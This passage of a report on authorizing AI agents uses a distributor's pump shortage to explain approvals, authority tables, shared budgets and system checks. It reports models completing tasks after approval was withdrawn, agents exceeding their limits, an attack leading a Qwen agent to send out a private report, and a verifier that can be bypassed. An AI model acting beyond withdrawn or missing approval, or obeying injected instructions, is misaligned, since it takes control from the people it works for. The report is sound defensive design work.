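5. If no approval passes, the order doesn't go out.

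At 14:00 the pump order would fail at the third step, because the tracking system would report that the truck had been found.

All the conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose that at 13:15 the operations manager, who knows about the truck, approves 130 extra pumps for a new customer, and that he withdraws this approval at 13:30 when the customer backs out. A careless check could ask whether some approval is still in force (the one from 10:00 is) and whether some approval rests on current facts (the one from 13:15 does). Both answers are yes, yet nobody currently approves of buying pumps now that the truck is on its way. In logical notation, the system needs

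∃ approval ∀ condition, not ∀ condition ∃ approval.

In words, one approval must meet every condition. It isn't enough for each condition to hold for some approval or other.

If the approvals and the orders are in separate systems, the approval system can issue a permit for one exact order, which works once and soon expires. But once issued, the permit stays valid until it expires, even if the manager changes her mind. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds in Santos-Grueiro's timing tests.

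The method depends on somebody recording why the manager said yes. If the manager types only "OK, buy them", the software has no fact about the truck to check. "We will have fewer than 450 pumps for Wednesday" is a better reason to record than "The truck is missing", because the manager cares about the shortage. If the carrier found the truck broken down and unable to deliver before Thursday, the truck would no longer be missing, but the distributor would still need the pumps.

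A company can also tie an approval to too much information. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, approvals depended on a whole record, so the system refused valid actions when someone changed an unrelated field. An approval tied to the truck's entire shipment record would lapse whenever the carrier updated the driver's phone number.

### Seventeen approvals that failed

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about approval faults in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The developers have since fixed them all. In 12 of the advisories, the approval never covered what the agent did. For example, a user approved the command shown on the screen, and the product ran it with extra parts that the screen had left out. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. In one case, a user approved running a script, somebody rewrote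 the script, and the old approval still let it run.

Setting an expiry time or checking the truck again would not have helped in the first 12 cases. The equivalent at the distributor is a manager who sees "130 pumps, $23,400" and approves an order that costs $27,300 with freight. The 17 cases can't show how common either fault is, because 13 of them concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro sorted them himself. They do show that a product can ask for permission properly and still do something its user never approved.

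Santos-Grueiro examined versions of LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used tools for building agents, and found that they carried out approved actions without rereading the approval or checking whether outside facts had changed. In one LangChain test, the facts changed while each action was waiting for approval. All 28 actions went through without valid authority, while a version with the added check blocked all 28. The models didn't run between the change and the action, so a more careful model wouldn't have helped.

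### Whether agents notice

In other situations, the agent has a chance to notice that its approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 office-style tasks, such as updating records, and told them to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the simulated owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Some agents got no signal, some received a short notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without valid authority.

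| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused the rest.)

The first column makes the models look slightly worse than they should, because it includes some runs in which they had no way to find out about the change. When their ordinary tools would have revealed it, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of 14 runs and Sonnet in 9 of 14.

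The notice worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool worked only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet checked in 12. So the distributor should have the tracking system send the agent a message when the truck turns up, rather than rely on the agent to check the feed again before ordering. The message can still arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the preparation and the final change together, before any notice could reach it.

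The tasks were artificial and each model faced each situation only once, so small differences between models mean little. The large drop after a notice is harder to dismiss, since it held for all five models when Santos-Grueiro compared matched runs. In three tasks from an existing customer service test, he also withdrew an approval just before the agent acted. Four of the models went ahead every time, and the test's official scoring still gave them full marks.

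### When nobody answers

Suppose the system refuses the order at 14:00, the agent asks the manager again, and she is in a meeting with her phone off. The agent should never treat silence as approval. If it did, it would have the most authority at night and on holidays, when nobody is watching. OpenAI requires every grant of permission to include a time after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. Santos-Grueiro's system likewise holds an action back when evidence is missing.

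Stopping to ask also carries a risk. If the truck really is lost and the supplier's offer expires while the agent waits, the distributor may owe the wholesaler $5,200 or leave the hospitals short. To reduce that risk, the agent's message should give the time by which it needs an answer, the name of a second person who can decide, and what it will do if neither replies. The agent may go to the second person if the first doesn't reply, but not if the first has said no, because it could then keep asking until it found a manager who agreed.

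While it waits, the agent can carry on with anything it already has permission to do. The warehouse can pick the 190 pumps that the two customers will get under any plan, and the agent can ask the supplier how long the offer stands.

The company can also approve a fallback in advance. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that fixed a software fault and then published the result. Their instructions named a separate test area as the fallback, and it had its own approval. In 12 runs by the three strongest models, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system, and the added check refused the attempt. The agent then published to the test area in 11 runs and stopped in the other. Without the check, the agent published to the live system in all 12 comparable runs.

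At the distributor, the fallback might be to ship the 190 pumps and tell both customers that the rest will be late. The manager would have to approve that beforehand, since a smaller or cheaper action isn't automatically permitted.

If the manager answers "yes" when her meeting ends at 18:00, she is approving an offer that may have expired four hours earlier. The agent shouldn't treat her answer as approval for a new offer at $210 a pump.

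## How to write down what an agent may do

Months earlier, the general manager could have answered most of the questions that interrupted her that week, such as whether the $25,000 limit includes freight or whether an agent may hire a carrier outside the routing guide. An authority table records these decisions in advance. It lists who or what may take which action, up to which limit and under which conditions.

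Many companies keep a simpler version for employees, often a single page listing job titles and the amount each may approve. That is enough for a clerk who already knows that her $5,000 limit applies only to approved carriers, but an agent's table needs more columns to state such conditions.

### Sorting actions by their effect

The list should start from what the agents can access. The people who run each system can list everything the agent's account can do there, then sort those actions by effect. If the distributor lists only the jobs it had in mind for its transportation agent, it will leave out actions nobody planned for, such as offering a load to any carrier in the database.

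| Effect | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing outside the agent's own notes | Opening a road-closure page |
| Disclose | Somebody else has the information | Giving a website the shipment number |
| Reserve | The company sets goods aside and can still release them | Holding 130 pumps |
| Commit | An outsider can hold the company to a promise | Sending a purchase order |
| Pay | The money has gone | Paying the supplier's invoice |

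Sorting permissions by type of action is more useful than sorting them by tool, though sorting by tool would be easier. An agent can use one email account to read a dispatcher's reply, disclose a shipment number and accept a carrier's offer, and the distributor will want a different rule for each. Looking something up in a carrier's portal counts as reading, but a separate rule restricts whose login the agent may use. Entering an arrival time in the shared records counts as disclosing, because colleagues will see it and act on it.

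The effects generally get more serious further down the table, with some exceptions. For example, telling a thief where a truck is could cost far more than paying a wrong invoice.

### Filling in a row

A limit needs a unit, a period and a list of what counts towards it, as in "$5,000 per load, including fuel, tolls and fees" rather than just "$5,000".

The next column names the sources the agent may rely on and the companies it may deal with. Sources need dates as well as names. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent that filled in security questionnaires and kept drawing on expired documents. The agent's developer, Cyber Sierra, solved this by recording each document's version and expiry date, so that the agent received only current ones. The distributor could do the same with insurance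 certificates.

Whether the company can undo an action often depends on when it tries. The distributor can cancel a purchase order for a fee on Tuesday morning, but by evening the pumps are on the road. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale, even when the record is easy to edit.

Each row also needs a responsible person and a deputy. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent more permission than they have themselves. If the transport manager can approve only up to $4,000, she shouldn't let her agent approve $5,000.

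The last column holds one of three answers: allow, refuse or ask. Dayos, which automates office software, chose among similar answers for its internal IT requests by considering how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Simple requests, such as password resets, make up 60% of the total, and its agent handles them alone. The agent diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to fix them, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. These figures are Dayos's own, published in IMDA's framework, and don't include an error rate.

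### Rows for the late truck

The distributor's table might contain these rows for the four decisions about the source, the carrier, the stock and the purchase.

| Action | Limit and conditions | Sources and counterparties | Can it be undone? | Responsible person | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read about the truck's location | No private data about the driver | Public pages, and the carrier's portal with the agent's own login | Nothing to undo | Transport manager | Allow |
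| Read with somebody else's login | None | None | No | Transport manager | Refuse |
| Disclose the shipment number | Only to ask about that load | The carrier hauling it, at contact details on file | No | Transport manager | Allow |
| Disclose it to anyone else | Only what the manager approves | Named in the request | No | Transport manager | Ask |
| Enter an arrival time | Marked "unconfirmed" unless the dispatch desk gave it | Dispatch desk or tracking service | Only until colleagues act on it | Transport manager | Allow |
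| Commit to a listed carrier | $5,000 per load, including all charges | Routing guide | For a fee, until pickup | Transport manager | Allow |
| Commit to any other carrier | Safety record, insurance and a call through a second channel | Named in the request | Not once it has the pumps | Transport manager | Ask |
| Hold stock that two orders need | Only the shortfall, until the last picking shift | Stock count from the same day | Yes | General manager | Allow |
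| Move stock between confirmed orders | Before release | The two orders | Until release | General manager | Ask |
| Commit to a routine purchase | $25,000 for one need, including freight and tax | Suppliers approved for that product | Usually, for a fee | General manager | Allow |
| Commit to any other purchase | Full cost and reason in one message | Named in the request | Usually, for a fee | General manager | Ask |
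| Pay an invoice | None | None | Rarely | Finance manager | Refuse |

With these rows, the transportation agent can read the road-closure page on Monday, but it can't use the login from the old email or give the shipment number to the outside tracking site without asking. On Tuesday it has to ask about the $4,200 carrier, although the price is under its limit. The warehouse agent lets staff pick 190 pumps, holds the 130 contested ones and asks who should get them. The procurement agent has to ask both because the valve supplier isn't approved for pumps and because the full cost is $27,300.

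### When no row applies, or several do

The table will have gaps, so the distributor needs a default. For example, no row covers an offer from the original carrier to store the pumps at its depot for $80 a night. A sensible default is for the agent to ask a person when one is available and otherwise leave things as they are. IMDA similarly suggests denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent tries something new that no approval policy covers.

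Several rows can also apply to the same action. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing agents' permissions and a program that checks each action before it runs. The program denies an action if no rule permits it, or if any rule forbids it, even when another rule permits it. If a permission depends on something that hasn't happened yet, such as a review, the action waits unless another rule already permits it. The distributor can use a stricter ranking, in which "refuse" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow".

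Under this ranking, a refusal can't have exceptions. If the distributor writes "refuse unlisted carriers" and later adds "allow them when the transport manager agrees", the second rule will have no effect. The distributor should therefore use "refuse" only for things no manager should approve on the spot, such as borrowing a login, and use "ask" for everything else it doesn't allow.

The table should also show who can change each limit. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this, which also gives one of three answers: it allows the action, blocks it, or requests only the missing information or approval. In the paper's example, a customer who capped a fare at $100 can raise the cap when the price reaches $120 because she set it, but she can't override the airline's rules. At the distributor, the transport manager could raise her agent's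 limit to $5,500 for one load, but she couldn't waive an insurance requirement that the finance manager had set.

Choosing the strictest answer doesn't help when two instructions both require action, like the hospitals-first rule and the sales manager's promise to the wholesaler. If the agent refuses to follow either, both orders will be late. The distributor therefore has to rank the instructions themselves:

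1. The general manager's decision about this shortage
2. Written standing rules
3. Instructions and promises from individual managers

Messages from customers, carriers and suppliers don't belong in this ranking because the agent should treat them as information, not instructions. The newest instruction shouldn't automatically take priority, because whoever emailed last would then decide who gets the pumps.

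### Limits that add up across agents

Even when each agent's limits are careful, together they can allow too much. Suppose the distributor had only its two original limits, and the transportation agent booked the urgent freight for the new pumps as a separate load.

| Commitment | Agent | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to recover the original load | Transportation | $4,200 | $5,000 per load |
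| 130 replacement pumps | Procurement | $23,400 | $25,000 per purchase order |
| Urgent freight for those pumps | Transportation | $3,900 | $5,000 per load |
| Total | | $31,500 | None |

Each commitment is within a limit, but together they cost $31,500 for one shortage. A manager who added the two limits would expect to spend at most $30,000, but the per-load limit applies to each load separately. The agents would also bring in 430 pumps to cover a shortage of 130.

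A shared budget for each shortage would prevent this. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the costs of everything the agents commit to because of one shortage, and *B* is the budget, then before each new commitment the system checks that

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*.

If the budget were $25,000, paying for the recovery truck would leave $20,800, so the procurement agent would have to ask before buying the pumps. A second limit could stop the agents from ordering more than the 130 missing pumps in total.

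The system, rather than an agent, should decide which shortage a commitment belongs to, perhaps by product and shipping date. Otherwise, an agent could get a fresh budget by treating the same problem as a new one. The system also has to check the budget and set the money aside in a single step, or two agents that both see $25,000 available at 9:00 could each spend most of it.

An agent may not know whether a commitment went through, for example if the connection drops as it sends a booking to a carrier. In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, a failed attempt still uses up its permission, because the action may have had an effect. The distributor could likewise keep the $4,200 in the total until the carrier confirms that it has no booking.

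The system needs to check related costs together. If the procurement agent first commits $23,400 to the pumps, the remaining $1,600 of the budget won't cover the $3,900 for freight, and the distributor will own 130 pumps that it can't collect. If the agent submits the pumps and freight together, the $27,300 total exceeds the budget, so the system refers the purchase to the general manager before the distributor has bought anything.

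In one of IMDA's examples, the human resources director at the data company Terminal 3 caps the month's total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin before the payroll agent starts. The agent could still pay one employee too much and another too little, but it can't keep adding small payments indefinitely.

### When one permission uses up another

The order of actions matters when there is a shared budget or a permission that an agent can use only a set number of times. Shivakumar and colleagues show that making such a permission more generous can block work that used to go through.

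Suppose the distributor allows two rush deliveries this week. The first permission on its list covers one delivery for the hospital group, and the second covers one for the wholesaler. The agent books the wholesaler's delivery, then the hospital group's, and both go through. The next week, a manager changes the first permission to cover either customer, and the agent books in the same order. The software counts each booking against the first permission on the list that covers it and hasn't run out, so the wholesaler's delivery now uses up the first permission. The second doesn't cover the hospital group, so the software blocks the hospital group's delivery. The agent could still book a second delivery for the wholesaler, which nobody intended.

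In this case, the manager could fix the problem by putting the narrower permission first, but that won't always work. Suppose one permission covers the wholesaler or the hospital group, and the other covers the wholesaler or a clinic. If the wholesaler's booking comes first, the software must use up one permission without knowing whether the hospital group or the clinic will need a delivery next. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no method can always choose correctly when future requests are unknown and earlier choices can't be changed. Other researchers had already shown this for digital media licences. The distributor can avoid the problem by giving each customer a separate permission, or reduce the damage by having the software ask a person when a permission runs out.

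Shivakumar and colleagues also built a check that compares the permissions before and after a change. Of 51 test changes, 21 preserved every sequence of actions that had worked before, and 30 broke at least one. The check approved all 21 and none of the 30. The researchers wrote all 51 changes themselves, so the result doesn't show how often real companies break their own workflows.

A change to an agent's permissions can be unsafe even if every old workflow still works. In one test, an agent was allowed to send the public parts of a private report to one person, once. Raising the limit to two kept every earlier workflow working but also let the agent send a second copy. After any change to its table, the distributor should therefore check that permitted work still goes through and that forbidden actions are still blocked.

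### Prompt rules and system checks

The distributor can put its rules in the agent's prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts work. An instruction such as "Use only carriers in the routing guide" makes the agent less likely to book an unlisted carrier but doesn't prevent it. The distributor could instead have its transportation system reject any booking whose carrier isn't in the guide. This check works even if the model misreads the instruction, overlooks it or concludes that an exception applies.

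A system check needs a fact that software can compare, such as a price, a supplier number or a time. A company can sometimes turn a judgement into such a fact by having a person record it. For example, the system could require an entry showing that a named employee vetted the carrier within the past year.

The checks also have to cover every route to the same result. If the transportation system rejects a carrier, the agent might accept the carrier's offer by email instead. Shivakumar and colleagues' guarantees depend on every relevant action passing through their program, so the distributor would have to route the agent's actions in its email and load board accounts through it too. The checks also have to happen early enough, because a check at booking is too late to stop the agent from telling an unvetted carrier where the truck is.

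*PolicyGuide* checks the agent's work against the whole procedure instead of checking only the final action. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the company's written policy into a chart of steps and branches. Each time the customer writes, a second model, the verifier, resumes from its last recorded place in the chart. It uses the customer's messages to determine what she wants, but takes facts about her eligibility only from the company's systems. It then gives the agent the next required step. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software stops the first attempt.

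The test used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Some tasks required the agent to refuse a request, and others to make a permitted change. An agent got credit for a task only if it succeeded in all four attempts. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average score across the three businesses rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from the phone company, whose policy has the most steps in a fixed order. Its score rose from 19% to 61%, while the shop's barely changed.

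In a smaller comparison, the agent had the same chart in its prompt but no verifier. The table covers only the permitted changes.

| Set-up | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the written policy | 19% | 56% | 5% |
| Same agent, with the chart in its prompt | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| Verifier with the written policy | 19% | 56% | 5% |
| Verifier with the chart | 35% | 69% | 68% |

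The improvement in completing permitted changes came from combining a clear procedure with something outside the agent that tracked which step it was on. Putting the chart in the agent's prompt helped it refuse forbidden changes at the airline and the phone company, but didn't help it complete permitted ones. A verifier without the chart didn't help with permitted changes either. This comparison included only 19 to 36 permitted tasks per business, but the phone company result is too large to be due to chance.

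The verifier is a language model and can be wrong. If an agent ignored its advice and immediately repeated a blocked change, the change would go through. With the verifier, still only 56% of the phone company runs reached the right result and met every procedural requirement, up from 17.5% without it. The verifier also costs about $0.40 per conversation, which is trivial beside a $27,300 order but could add up over thousands of tracking queries. The distributor could use fixed checks for its spending limits and approved suppliers, and use a verifier only for longer procedures such as vetting a carrier.

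### Singapore's official guidance

IMDA's framework is the most detailed official guidance considered here. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, dates the first version to 22 January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The new version explains when to use system checks rather than prompt rules. IMDA prefers the checks, especially for riskier actions, partly because users write prompts differently. It recommends using models as safeguards against risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content.

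The framework also recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and its own identity, traceable to a person or department. If the distributor's three agents shared one login, the distributor couldn't tell from its records which of them had spent the money.

IMDA's framework uses "authority" to mean the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions make possible, which is closer to what this report calls access. This could mislead a company, because restricting an agent's tools does not settle the question of authority. The framework also counts an action as unauthorized if the agent skips an approval that company policy requires, and the agent's tools may well allow that.

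The framework suggests human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. It lists sending communications as irreversible. Taken literally, that would make the transportation agent ask before every message to a dispatch desk, so the distributor's table lets it message the carrier already hauling the load without asking. An example of an unusual action is more useful for logistics: if an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median, a person should review it. Software can easily measure route length, and a spending limit might miss the problem.

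IMDA's advice to deny actions that no approval policy covers is stricter than OpenAI's guidance for its models, which lets an agent fill in missing details when the stakes are low. A company can use both by letting the agent choose the wording of a message or the order of its searches, while the company's systems block any commitment that no row permits. The evidence for IMDA's framework is mainly case studies in which companies describe their own controls, and it doesn't show whether agents overstep less often at companies that follow the framework.

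### Testing the table

The distributor's test should include deliberately unclear cases, in which the instructions don't cover the situation, conflict or rest on facts that have changed, because a test of only ordinary orders will mostly show that the agent can handle those. The distributor can write several cases for each row. For the row about routine purchases, one case could offer pumps at $24,900 including freight and another at $25,100. A third could give the freight cost only in the last message, and in a fourth the missing truck could turn up just before the agent orders. In some cases, the manager should be away and never answer.

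The test should also include cases where the agent's authority is clear, because an agent that asks about everything will never overstep. It should count completed tasks, oversteps and unnecessary questions separately. Here is an invented result from 300 runs.

| | No overstep | Overstep |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 231 | 24 |
| Task not completed | 42 | 3 |

The agent completed 85% of the tasks and overstepped in 9% of the runs. If the distributor looked only at completion, it would count the 24 runs in the top right corner as successes.

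An agent can also score well on safety while doing its job poorly. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, an attacker tried to make an agent send out a private report. An agent using the Qwen model sent it in 15 of 20 runs without protection, and in none with their permission checks. But with or without the checks, it completed the legitimate task in only 5 of 20 runs, because the attack distracted it.

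The number of runs limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without an overstep. If its true overstep rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If 20 loads a month produce unclear situations like those in the test, a 1% rate means one overstep every five months on average. If 200 loads do, it means two a month. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the distributor would need about 3,000 runs without an overstep.

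The runs also have to be independent, so repeating the same few cases isn't enough. In AuthorizationBench, oversteps tended to recur in the same tasks. Suppose an agent always oversteps in one kind of situation out of 20 and never in the others. Running ten randomly chosen situations 30 times each gives 300 runs but has a 60% chance of missing the problem (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Running 300 different situations once each would almost certainly find it.

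IMDA recommends testing agents separately and together. The $31,500 total would show up only in a joint test, because each agent stays within its own limits. The distributor should also test the system checks by having a person try forbidden actions from each agent's account. The consultancy Knovel did something similar for the Singapore property company City Developments. It used seven accounts with different access to four areas of the business, and asked increasingly indirect questions about information that each account shouldn't see.

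Testers need to check what an agent discloses while it works, as well as the final result. In a trial by Google and the Singapore government, an agent filling in applications for social assistance included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it assumed it should use all the information it had.

A clean result applies only to the version the distributor tested. IMDA suggests a light review for small prompt changes and a full review for a new model or greater autonomy. The distributor should therefore ask its vendor to announce model changes in advance, so that the distributor can rerun the test before they take effect.

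### Can the rules ever be complete?

No table can anticipate everything that might go wrong with a truck, so the default covers actions nobody thought of, such as paying for storage. Rows that are too broad cause more trouble than missing rows, because the agent finds a rule that allows the action and never reaches the default.

Even people who write rules for a living can leave out a requirement, and Shivakumar and colleagues' program can enforce only the requirements that someone has declared. Their original policy for the private report required the agent to send only text classed as public, but didn't require that text to come from the report. When they replayed messages recorded in their trials, this policy let through five that contained other text. They added a rule about where the text came from, which blocked all five. They note that other text could still get out if the agent first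 ran it through the same tool that removes private details.

The distributor should therefore write narrow "allow" rows and let the default handle the rest. The manager notices when a row is too narrow, because the agent asks an unnecessary question, but may miss a row that is too broad, because the unwanted purchase looks like any other. Each question also shows the manager where a new row might help, so the table can improve with use.

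### Do tight rules remove the agent's value?

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that agents can be made safer without getting much less done, despite the opposite objection that an agent that keeps asking is too slow to be useful. They tested three models on airline and retail tasks, 492 runs in all. At least one change broke a policy or lacked permission in 75 runs without their system and in 8 runs with it. The share of successful tasks stayed the same or rose in five of the six combinations of model and business, and fell from 87.7% to 85.1% in the other.

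When a customer changes one passenger's travel date, the system cancels only the approvals that depended on that date and keeps those for the other passengers. In a scripted test that allowed four answers from the user, this method completed 91.7% of the cases safely. A version that sought every approval again after each change completed only 25%, because it ran out of answers before finishing. A version that kept relying on old approvals also completed 25% safely, and took unauthorized actions in 702 cases. The comparison supports asking only for the missing approval, although the customers were simulated and the method requires somebody to specify correctly which approvals depend on which facts.

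The distributor can also make its table less strict one row at a time. Suppose it adds a row telling the agent to ask about storage charges under $100, and the manager approves the first 40 requests. By the same calculation as for the test runs, her true refusal rate could still be as high as about 7%, but the average loss from not asking would then be at most $7 per request, so she could reasonably change the row's answer from "ask" to "allow". Forty good experiences with unlisted carriers would be much weaker grounds for allowing them without asking, because a 7% chance of a dishonest carrier would put 300 pumps at risk each time.
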